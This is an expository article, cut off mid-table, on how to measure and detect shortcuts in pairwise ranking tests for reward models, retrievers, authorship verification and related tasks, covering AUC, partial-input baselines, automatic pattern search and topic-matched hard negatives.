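# Hard negatives and shortcut detection in preference and pairwise ranking tasks

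## What a pairwise ranking test measures and how a shortcut passes it

A pairwise ranking test evaluates a model that scores items. Each test case has an anchor (such as a prompt, search query, reference text or database record), a positive that should rank higher for that anchor, and a negative that should rank lower. The model passes the case if it scores the positive above the negative. Researchers use this format for search engines and for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They also use it for authorship verification, where the positive is another text by the anchor's author; record matching, where the positive describes the same person or product as the anchor; and link prediction, the task of guessing which connections in a network are real.

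In all these fields, if the negatives differ from the positives in topic, wording, date, length or source, a model can pass the test using that difference alone. Its score is then weak evidence of the ability the designer wanted to measure.

### Pairwise accuracy and AUC

The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the positive comes out ahead. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, write it as

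$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the better ("chosen") response, *y_r* the worse ("rejected") one, *R* the model's score and *D* the set of test pairs. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses gets 50%. The formula gives no credit for ties, which are rare when scores have many decimal places. A crude rule that gives many items the same score needs a convention for ties, and counting each as half a point keeps the result of guessing at 50%.

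AUC, the other common score, looks at first like a different kind of thing. The letters stand for the area under a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. To draw it, sort all items by score and walk down the list from the top. At each positive the curve climbs one step, and at each negative it moves one step to the right, with steps sized so that it ends at height 1 and width 1. Every step to the right adds a thin column to the area below. The height of that column is the share of positives already passed, which is the share of positives that outscore this particular negative. Adding up the columns averages that share over all the negatives. The area is therefore the share of all positive–negative pairs that the model puts in the right order:

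$$\text{AUC} = P\left(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\left(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\right)$$

where *s* is the score, *x⁺* a randomly drawn positive and *x⁻* a randomly drawn negative.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this interpretation to radiology with an example. One reader had rated 109 CT images, 58 from patients without disease and 51 from patients with it, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Taking one image from each group gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 possible pairs. Hanley and McNeil gave one point for each pair in which the diseased patient's image had the higher rating and half a point for each tie. The total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 per pair, which equals the area under the curve through the reader's ratings.

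Pairwise accuracy compares a positive only with a negative for the same anchor, whereas AUC, when an evaluator pools all items, also compares the positive for one anchor with the negatives for every other. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, show that pooling can hide poor ranking within a group. Their toy data has two groups. The first contains positives with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative at 0.4, and the second contains a positive at 0.6 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.3. The model orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.889, but within the second group it orders only one of two pairs correctly, which is chance level.

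Sudjianto and Liu also prove that, in general, the overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for every combination of a group of positives with a group of negatives, each weighted by its share of the pairs. A different mix of negatives can therefore change the AUC even if no score changes. For models that sort items into several classes, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) likewise distinguishes the average of AUCs computed within classes from the AUC of one pooled curve.

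### Four systems that rank

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers fit it to human or AI preferences and then use it to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. The usual fitting method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, state it as

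$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\right)\right]$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt doesn't change it. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero, which is a good reason to prefer pairwise accuracy over a pooled AUC for reward models. Any feature that raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones lowers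 the loss, whether that feature is correctness or just length.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that follows plain-language instructions instead of using a fitted scoring function. It may compare both candidates with the anchor and pick the better one, or rate each candidate separately. Evaluators also use such models to produce the labels. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether captions fit images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 to 0.61 between o3 and individual human annotators, and 0.64 to 0.68 between the annotators.

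Many search systems use dense retrievers for the first pass. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that turns the query and each document into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and usually scores relevance as the inner product of the query's and document's embeddings. Since a document's embedding does not depend on the query, the system can compute millions of them in advance. The drawback is that the model must compress each document before the query is available.

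A cross-encoder avoids that compression. It takes the anchor and one item, such as a query and a document, as a single input and returns one score for the pair. Each word of the query can therefore affect how the model processes each word of the document. But no scores can be computed before the query arrives, so searching a million documents would take a million passes through the model. Engineers therefore use a fast retriever to select a short list and the cross-encoder to rerank it.

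### Intended signal and shortcut

The intended signal is the property a test is meant to measure, such as correctness, relevance or authorship. A shortcut is another feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration. A small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the objects' position instead of their shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos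 and colleagues point out that no number of test pictures with the original arrangement can separate these rules. Separating them requires pictures that break the link between shape and position.

They also observe that the choice of intended rule lies with people, who in this case expect shape to decide. The same goes for ranking. Topic is a shortcut in a test of whether a passage answers a question, but it is the intended signal for a system that sorts documents by subject. (Geirhos and colleagues reserve the word "shortcut" for the decision rule and call what it uses a "shortcut feature". Ye and colleagues, writing about reward models, apply the word to the features themselves: wordiness, an agreeable tone, flattery of the user's opinions.)

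A shortcut can come from the subject matter, for example when correct answers happen to be longer, or from how the data was built. Liu and colleagues point out that, to save money, builders of earlier reward-model benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model could then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead had one model write both responses, which made the two much more alike. In one pair, the explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word, "superposition" in the correct one and "entanglement" in the wrong one. A reward model they tested scored the correct explanation 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. That counts as a pass, though by the Bradley–Terry formula the scores give the correct explanation a 50.2% probability of being preferred.

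### Two uses of "hard negative"

A hard negative is a negative example that resembles the positive one. People use the term for two practices with different aims, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Engineers mine hard negatives for training by running a retriever over the collection and taking documents that it scores highly but that are not relevant. Zhan and colleagues explain that training on random negatives amounts to minimising the total ordering errors across the collection, and a few difficult queries, whose relevant document may rank a hundred thousand places down, can dominate that total. Training on the top-ranked negatives counts only errors near the top of the list, where users look. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) describes training a reranker on equal parts random and mined negatives, on the grounds that very easy negatives teach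 it little and very difficult ones are often relevant documents with a wrong label.

To find out what a ranker relies on, an evaluator needs matched negatives, which are chosen or written to equal the positive on a named feature. If accuracy falls when the negatives share the positive's topic, the ranker was relying partly on topic. Mined negatives do not support this kind of inference, because the evaluator knows only that some model scored them highly. The reasons may have been topic, shared vocabulary, a quirk of that model or real relevance.

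A ranker trained on hard negatives can still learn shortcuts. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports on retrievers trained on a mixture of mined negatives and negatives written by a language model. The retrievers learned to recognise the written ones by traces of machine style, without needing to judge relevance. After that, only the mined negatives provided useful training.

Some datasets combine the two practices. *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, includes negatives found by web search that are on the query's topic but lack the information needed to answer it. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can find papers from other fields whose ideas could solve a stated research problem. Each query comes with one positive and 150 negatives. Three retrievers had ranked most of the negatives highly, and a language model had rated all of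 them as not useful. Fifty share a topic with the paper behind the query, fifty share a topic only with the positive, and fifty share neither. The best of eleven retrievers placed the positive in its top ten for 26% of queries, compared with 7% for random order. A language model that reranked the same candidates did so for 81%, so the positives can be found, but not through most of what retrievers measure.

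### One rule, two scores

An invented example shows how much a ranker's score depends on the negatives. The anchors are 1,000 questions. Each positive is a passage that answers its question, and the intended signal is whether a passage contains the answer. The collection covers ten equally common topics, and every positive is on the same topic as its question. The ranker being tested picks whichever of the two passages is on the question's topic, and chooses at random if both are.

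When the negatives are drawn at random, 900 of the 1,000 pairs have a negative on another topic, and the rule gets all of those right. In the other 100, the negative happens to share the question's topic, so the rule flips a coin and gets about 50 right. It scores about 95% without checking whether any passage answers the question. If every negative instead comes from the question's own topic, with the same questions and positives, the rule flips a coin on all 1,000 pairs and its accuracy falls to about 50%. In general, if a share *q* of the negatives is on the anchor's topic, the rule's expected accuracy is 1 − *q*/2, so whoever picks the negatives can set the score anywhere between 50% and 100%.

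Two more hypothetical rankers are useful for comparison. The first, the answer reader, ignores topic and ranks the answering passage higher in 80% of pairs, whatever the negative. The second, the combined ranker, ranks by topic when the two passages differ in topic and otherwise does as well as the answer reader.

| Ranker | Random negatives | Same-topic negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Topic rule | 95% | 50% |
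| Answer reader | 80% | 80% |
| Combined ranker | 98% | 80% |

On random negatives, the topic rule beats the answer reader by 15 points and trails the combined ranker by only 3. On same-topic negatives, it can't distinguish the candidates. Someone who saw only the first column would discard the answer reader, the only ranker that relies solely on the ability the test was meant to measure. A high score in that column doesn't show whether a ranker uses topic, since a very good answer reader could also reach 95%. Next-sentence prediction, an early training task for language models, had the same design, with the wrong sentence taken from another document and so usually from another topic.

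A model's accuracy depends on the negatives it is tested against, so a reported score of 95% is incomplete without a description of them. Beňová and colleagues measured this effect in the image–text model CLIP, using 100 captions as anchors and photographs as items. CLIP scored the correct photograph above 95.6% of randomly drawn ones. The figure was 86.7% against photographs that the benchmark's designers had picked to differ from the caption in one element, such as the verb, and 77.4% against wrong photographs that other models had retrieved. It fell to 23.3% against the wrong photographs in CLIP's own top ten, as expected, since they were there because CLIP had scored them highly. On a second benchmark, SugarCrepe, the designers' negatives were harder than those that other models had retrieved, so mined negatives are not always the harder kind.

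An evaluator looks for shortcuts first, because nobody can match negatives on a feature that nobody has thought of, and then builds negatives that match the positives on the features found. These negatives need checking before the scores mean much. A negative that is as good as the positive lowers accuracy just as a hard one does, and the matching procedure can leave traces that the model uses as a new shortcut. The evaluator then scores the model on the checked negatives and keeps the easier ones as a control, so that the drop in accuracy is visible. These steps should come before asking what a model that still ranks well has learned.

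## Finding candidate shortcuts before building negatives

An evaluator can look for shortcuts in a set of pairs before testing any model on it. The easiest way is to list how the positives and negatives could differ and read some of the pairs. The evaluator can then score simple rules that each use one of the differences, train models that see only part of the input, and run a program that looks for predictive features nobody listed.

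### Listing the differences

Positives and negatives are usually collected in different ways. For example, annotators may have picked the positives, while the negatives were drawn at random. Any difference in collection can make the items themselves differ, so the list of candidate shortcuts should start with how the pairs were made and then cover the subject matter.

| Task | Differences to list |
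|---|---|
| Reward models | length, headings and lists, apologies, format of the final answer, which model wrote the response |
| Search and retrieval | topic, words shared with the query, document length, date, website, position of the answer in the document |
| Authorship verification | topic, genre, date, platform, names that recur in one author's texts |
| Record matching | identical strings, missing fields, source database |
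| Link prediction | number of existing links, earlier links between the same two items, time since the last link |

The next step is to read a few dozen pairs, which is tedious but catches errors that no list would include. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Wu and colleagues found in the mathematics section of RewardBench, an early and popular benchmark for reward models. The correct solutions gave their final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A rule that looks for `\boxed{}` would rank such pairs correctly without doing any mathematics. The paper also points out that GPT-4 had decided which response was better for some of the harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Finding that bias requires a record of how the labels were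 made, because reading the pairs wouldn't reveal it.

Evaluators should read the pairs in the form the model receives them, because the code that prepares the data can add a shortcut that the original files don't contain. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found such a shortcut when they reran LoRe, a published method for fitting reward models to individual users' tastes. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the formatted rejected responses contained the brackets, quotation marks and commas of a Python list. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, the list was empty and the rejected response was just a pair of brackets.

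With this error, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides the same way and dropped the empty responses, it fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model the method was supposed to improve on. The held-out pairs had passed through the same code as the training pairs, so they contained the same error and testing on them did not reveal it.

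### Scoring one-feature rules

The evaluator can turn each difference on the list into a ranking rule. "Longer wins" scores each item by its word count, "newer wins" by its date, and "more overlap wins" by the share of the anchor's words that also appear in the item. The evaluator then computes each rule's pairwise accuracy. In membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data, researchers call such rules blind baselines because they don't use the model.

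What matters is the distance from 50% in either direction. If "longer wins" gets 35%, then "shorter wins" gets 65%, and a trained model can learn that just as easily. Small distances may be noise. For *n* independent pairs, the standard error of a rule at chance level is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so with 1,000 pairs a useless rule will usually score between 47% and 53%, and with 100 pairs between 40% and 60%. The range is wider if many pairs share an anchor, since those pairs are not independent.

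A plausible rule can score near chance across a whole dataset. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted the preferred response in 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences from five countries, and character count did so in 49.6%. Length may still matter within parts of such a dataset. If the longer response wins 70% of pairs for one kind of prompt and 30% of an equal number of pairs for another, always choosing the longer response scores 50% overall. A model that can tell the prompts apart can score 70% by choosing the longer response for the first kind and the shorter for the second. So rules should be scored separately for each category of anchor (here, each kind of prompt).

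Several weak rules can also add up to a strong one. To check for this, the evaluator can fit a small model to all the listed features at once. For each pair it takes the positive's features minus the negative's, multiplies each difference by a weight and passes the sum through the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\left[f_k(x,y^+) - f_k(x,y^-)\right]\right)$$

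Here *f_k* is the *k*-th feature and *w_k* is its weight. The model's accuracy on held-out anchors measures how well the listed features together predict the label. It gives no information about features missing from the list.

### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline can reveal shortcuts without a list of candidates. The evaluator removes a part of the input that the task should require, trains an otherwise normal model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs. For example, a reward model can be trained on responses without prompts, or a retriever's scoring model on documents without queries. If the response-only model gets 75% accuracy, something in the responses alone predicts the label, even if nobody can say what it is. Keeping only the anchor is pointless in a pairwise test because both items share it, so the model gives them the same score.

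The method became well known through natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone correctly labelled about 67% of the examples in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with about a third for guessing. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and they tended to use the same tricks, such as adding a negation to produce a contradiction.

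Truncation is a milder form of the same test. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models*, Boytsov, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared rankers built for long documents with a baseline that reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). On standard collections, the long-document rankers either did worse than the baseline or beat it by about 5% at most on average. The researchers suspected that the relevant passage usually came early in the document, and they found evidence of this in at least two test sets. They then built a collection in which the relevant passage never fell within the first 512 tokens. On this collection, the baseline did about as well as random ranking, and the long-document rankers, which had previously performed about equally, differed widely. Reading the opening is a good way to judge many documents, but a collection on which the baseline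 nearly matches the long-document rankers can't show whether a ranker uses the rest of the text.

A quicker variant takes a model already trained on the full input and deletes part of the input at test time. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. In one experiment, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one, either with or without the question in its input. The researchers then checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was right. Without any reward model, accuracy averaged 64.4% over four sets of problems.

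| Solutions to choose from | Reward model sees the question | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

With 16 solutions, the reward model added 2.1 points when it was given the question and 1.7 when it wasn't. With four solutions, removing the question halved the gain. These gains are too small to rely much on the exact proportions, but the reward model was clearly still useful without the question.

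Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, but their other experiments suggest that the question also matters. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones, or pairing the question with another problem's solution, changed the scores more than deleting the question did. Neither change would have affected the scores of a model that ignored the question. A more natural reading is that the reward model compares the solution with the question when the question is present, and judges the solution alone when it isn't.

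The model can manage without the question partly because a written solution often restates the problem, so much of the question is still there after the deletion. The candidates are also all attempts at the same problem, and hardly any will be a flawless solution to a different one. The model would need the question to reject negatives of that kind.

Deleting part of the input at test time measures how much an existing model depends on that part. Accuracy may drop partly because the input is unfamiliar, since the model never saw a solution without a question in training. A baseline trained on partial input adapts to the missing part and can find patterns that the full model did not need to learn. The evaluator therefore has to train such a baseline to find out how well the partial input predicts the label.

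### Searching for features automatically

A successful partial-input baseline doesn't reveal which patterns it used. Automatic search is meant to identify them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example, such as a check for more than 300 words. A second language model checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the lines that fail.

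The pipeline then runs every surviving pattern on the dataset and tests whether it is associated with a label. It uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least that strong arising by chance. When hundreds of patterns are tested, some will look significant by chance, so the pipeline corrects for the number of tests and keeps only patterns whose association also appears in held-out data.

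It measures the strength of each link with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio compares the odds of a label among items with the pattern to the odds among items without it:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{chosen}\mid \text{pattern})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{chosen}\mid \text{no pattern})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid \text{no pattern})}$$

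A ratio of 1 means the pattern carries no information about the label. For patterns that are associated with rejected responses, "chosen" and "rejected" swap places in the formula, so the ratio is again above 1.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, and ran it separately on each of the six subsets. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Label it goes with | Share with that label | Odds ratio |
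|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | refusal phrase, where the prompt concerns personal information | chosen | 100% | 161 |
| Safety | apology | chosen | 89% | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 86% | 22.7 |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 82% | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 81% | 6.1 |
| Factuality | section headings | chosen | 47% | 2.8 |
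| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 84% | 2.0 |

The factuality row shows why the share alone can mislead. In that row, 47% of responses with section headings were the chosen ones, which is below half but well above chance. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 come with one good response and three bad ones, so a random response has about a 25% chance of being the good one. Dividing the odds for responses with headings (0.47 to 0.53) by the odds ratio of 2.83 gives odds of about 0.31 for responses without headings, or a 24% chance. Responses with headings are therefore about twice as likely to be the chosen ones.

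If every response with the pattern was chosen, the formula divides by zero and the ratio is infinite, so the figure of 161 presumably comes from a standard correction for empty cells. Its size then depends mainly on how many such responses there were. A statistical test also can't determine whether the pattern is a shortcut, so the evaluator has to judge. When someone asks for a stranger's home address, refusing is the right answer, and a safety test ought to reward it. The apology is a better candidate for a shortcut, because a response can apologise and then comply, or refuse without apologising.

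The ties subset contains questions with several equally correct answers, and Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as built to be neutral in length. Yet 84% of the responses that were much longer than their prompt were wrong, compared with about 72% of the rest. They interpret this as the known link between length and reward, but it runs opposite to the usual complaint that reward models overvalue long responses. A reward model that did so would lose points on this subset. The correlation between formatting and preference also differs between subsets. Headings are associated with chosen responses in factuality, while bullet points and bold text are associated with rejected ones in focus. A single formatting rule scored on the whole benchmark could miss both patterns.

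In the subset that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Either those responses contain no surface cue, or the cue can't be written as a line of code. The method can't express topic, tone or general style well, and these are among the most common shortcuts. A response-only baseline could detect some of them, so the two methods work best together.

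### What a baseline's success or failure implies

A near-chance score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, and a high score does not show that every model that does well on the dataset relies on them.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a model given only part of the input can miss a shortcut. They built artificial versions of a language inference dataset in which a trivial pattern gives away the label but is visible only in the full input. One way to do this is to add a code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, chosen so that neither predicts the label alone but the combination does. A model that sees both sentences can then get the label from the code words without understanding either sentence, but a model that sees only one sentence gains nothing from them.

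Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI data. Other researchers had treated the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong as the hard part of the dataset, supposedly free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise as well, and it solved 15% of these examples.

A ranking dataset can easily contain a shortcut that a partial-input baseline misses. Take two queries, one about boiling eggs and one about repotting orchids, and two passages, one answering each query. Each passage is the positive for its own query and the negative for the other. A model given only the passages must rank the same one higher both times, so it gets exactly one of the two pairs right. Over a dataset built this way, the document-only baseline scores 50%, yet a rule that matches the passage's topic to the query's topic gets every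 pair right. Topic match and word overlap are relations between the anchor and the item, so a baseline given only one of the two can't detect them. One-feature rules are therefore still worth scoring after a partial-input baseline scores at chance.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the opposite inference in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (NLI is short for natural language inference). They built a set of 600 examples by editing the premises and leaving the hypotheses unchanged. A hypothesis-only model would therefore give the same answer as before, even where the edit had made that answer wrong. They found that RoBERTa, a language model trained on the full input of a dataset with known artifacts, could override the default answer and respond to the new premise. So the artifacts in its training data had not stopped it from learning to use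 the context.

Their result shows only that a strong baseline is poor evidence that the model relies on the artifacts alone. The model may still use them. An evaluator can run the same test on a ranker by keeping both items unchanged and editing the anchor so that the other item becomes the right one. A ranker that uses the anchor should reverse its preference.

Another check, which needs no new data, is to measure the full model's accuracy on the pairs that a response-only baseline gets wrong. Suppose the baseline gets 70% of pairs right and the full model gets 85%. The full model might be right on every pair that the baseline gets right and guess at random on the rest, or it might be 85% accurate on both groups. Its accuracy on the baseline's misses would be 50% in the first case and 85% in the second. Wrongly labelled pairs tend to collect among those misses, though, so low accuracy there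 is a reason to check the labels before blaming the model.

Ravuru and Srivastava similarly tested individual features. They trained RoBERTa and an older model, BERT, on MNLI, another language inference dataset, and had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If a model then gave the associated label a lower probability, it had been using the pattern or something removed along with it. Of ten patterns that predicted the label in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 10, was a premise containing a word such as "always" followed by a hypothesis containing a word such as "never". Neither model met the threshold for using it, but this is weak evidence because a test on only 27 edited examples would miss many real effects.

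The three patterns that BERT used but RoBERTa did not are better evidence. Both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same edited examples, so the difference lies in the models. A feature that one model ignores may still let another pass the test. An evaluator who plans to compare several models should therefore match the negatives on every feature that predicts the label but isn't part of the intended signal, even if the first model tested ignores it.

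## Negatives from the same topic, conversation or document

Subject matter is usually the first feature to match, because a negative drawn at random is nearly always about something else. Evaluators can rarely measure directly what a text is about. They match on a stand-in instead, such as a forum, a link or a conversation that texts on one subject tend to share. Four kinds are common, from loosest to strictest:

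| Two texts share | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| a topic label | posts in the same online forum | the subtopic: "summer plans" can mean a holiday or a part-time job |
| a link or a question | tweets linking to one article, answers to one question | the aspect of the subject that each text picks out |
| a conversation | the two sides of a phone call | each speaker's own circumstances |
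| a document | two paragraphs of one article | the position in the document |

Stricter matching leaves fewer pairs. A collection of 10,000 texts contains about 50 million pairs. If the texts fall into ten equally common topics, about 5 million of those pairs share a topic. If the texts are the two sides of 5,000 phone calls, only 5,000 pairs share a conversation, and each text has just one possible partner. That is still plenty for a test, but every further condition, such as similar dates or a reliable label, reduces the number again. Some tasks also rule out the strictest matching. Most documents have a single author, so an authorship test can't take its negatives from the anchor's own document.

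The formula given earlier for the topic rule, 1 − *q*/2, holds only if every positive is on the anchor's topic. If only a share *p* of them are, and the rule also guesses when neither item is on that topic, its expected accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

*q* is again the share of negatives on the anchor's topic, and the rule drops to chance when *p* equals *q*. Two authorship benchmarks instead put every negative on the anchor's topic, while many or all of their positives were on other topics. The rule then scores below 50%, and a model can do well by picking the item that is off the anchor's topic.

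### Two tweets with one link

In *The effect of wording on message propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) asked whether wording affects how often people share a tweet. Famous authors and popular subjects attract more retweets however the tweet is worded, so comparing random tweets would mostly measure fame and subject. Many people tweet the same link twice in different words, so Tan and colleagues collected 1.77 million such pairs and checked which tweet in each pair got more retweets.

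The two tweets in a pair still differ in timing. Readers may prefer the earlier one because it was new, or the later one because the earlier one had gone stale. To measure this, the researchers used another 632,000 pairs in which an author had posted the same text twice, changing only the spacing, so wording can't explain any difference in retweets. The retweet counts agreed best when the second tweet came within 12 hours of the first and the author had more than 5,000 followers. Within those limits the correlation between the two counts was 0.85, compared with 0.31 for the other identical pairs. The researchers therefore applied both limits to the pairs with different wording. Other evaluators could run the same check on any dataset that contains identical items, since any difference in their outcomes must come from something the matching has missed.

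The researchers then dropped the half of the pairs with the most similar wording, allowed each author at most 50 pairs, and kept only the top and bottom 5% by difference in retweets. This left 11,404 pairs, or 0.6% of the original number, in which the later tweet had at least 10 more retweets than the earlier one or at least 15 fewer. The wording and retweet filters together kept only one pair in twenty, so at least 228,000 pairs must have met the limits on time and followers. Those limits therefore cut the data by a factor of eight at most.

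People found the task hard. In an online experiment, 106 people judged samples from a set of 100 pairs, and their average accuracy was 61.3%. The majority vote of the 39 judgements on each pair was right 73% of the time. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that controlled for neither author nor topic, in which two people scored between 73.8% and 81.2%. A simple classifier that compared the two tweets' words, length, resemblance to headlines and similar features reached 66.5% on the matched pairs and 65.6% on 1,770 new pairs from other authors. It did better than the average person, though on a different sample of pairs.

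The researchers also trained a classifier on unmatched data, the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in a large collection. It used the author's follower count and the time of posting as well as the words. It was 98.8% accurate on data of the same kind but only 55.9% accurate on the matched pairs. Removing the follower count and retraining did not help, so the problem lay in the words. The words it weighted most heavily in a tweet's favour included "bieber", "teen" and "houston", which mostly indicate subject or audience. The classifier trained on matched pairs gave high weight to words such as "breaking", "official" and "win", which an author can add to or leave out of a tweet about the same article.

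### Right and wrong answers to one question

Matching negatives by question is about as strict as matching them by link, and it suits tests of correctness. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measures what matching by question adds in training. The paper studies methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to one question and checking how much they agree. These methods need a component that can tell whether two answers state the same fact.

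General-purpose text encoders are bad at separating correct answers from wrong ones on the same topic. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, as in "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid". The embeddings of the two versions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The shared topic kept the embeddings close even though the answers contradicted each other.

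The researchers therefore trained an encoder on triples. The anchor is a correct answer, the positive is another correct answer to the same question, and the negative is a wrong answer to it. With *s* as the similarity of two embeddings, the loss for one triple is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; s(x,y^-) - s(x,y^+) + 0.2\right)$$

The loss is zero once the positive is at least 0.2 more similar to the anchor than the negative is. Suppose two correct answers have a similarity of 0.95. A contradictory answer at 0.91 gives a loss of 0.16, so training continues to push it away. An answer to an unrelated question might have a similarity near 0, which gives a loss of zero, so the encoder learns nothing from it.

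Hoche and colleagues compared four versions of the encoder on 18 combinations of models and datasets. The AUC here is the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one.

| Training of the encoder | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| positives only, no negatives | 0.650 |
| none | 0.679 |
| negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| negatives from the same question | 0.759 |

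Training with negatives from other questions produced about a third of the total gain over the untrained encoder. Negatives from the same question did better on all six datasets, by 0.027 to 0.123. The training questions were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the choice of negatives. These scores measure how useful the encoder is in a larger system, so they are indirect evidence about what it learned, but one would expect this pattern if topic were enough to separate answers to different questions.

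Matching on the question excludes any question that the language model always gets right or always gets wrong, because each triple needs two correct answers and one wrong answer. The remaining questions are of medium difficulty for that model. Another language model graded the answers, and any correct answer that it marked wrong became a false negative.

### Another author in the same conversation

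In authorship verification, a model has to recognise an author by style, but each author also tends to write about the same topics. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested how much of a model's success comes from topic. They used comments from 100 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums). Each test case is a triple of an anchor comment, a positive by the same author and a negative by someone else. The model picks the comment whose embedding is closer to the anchor's.

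Wegmann and colleagues drew the negative at random, from the anchor's subreddit or from the anchor's conversation. They kept the anchors and positives the same at all three levels, so any change in a model's score comes from the negatives. Here is the accuracy of RoBERTa, both as its developers released it and after further training on triples of each kind:

| Negatives in training | Tested on random negatives | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on same conversation |
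|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 63% | 58% | 53% |
| random | 77% | 65% | 59% |
| same subreddit | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| same conversation | 70% | 69% | 68% |

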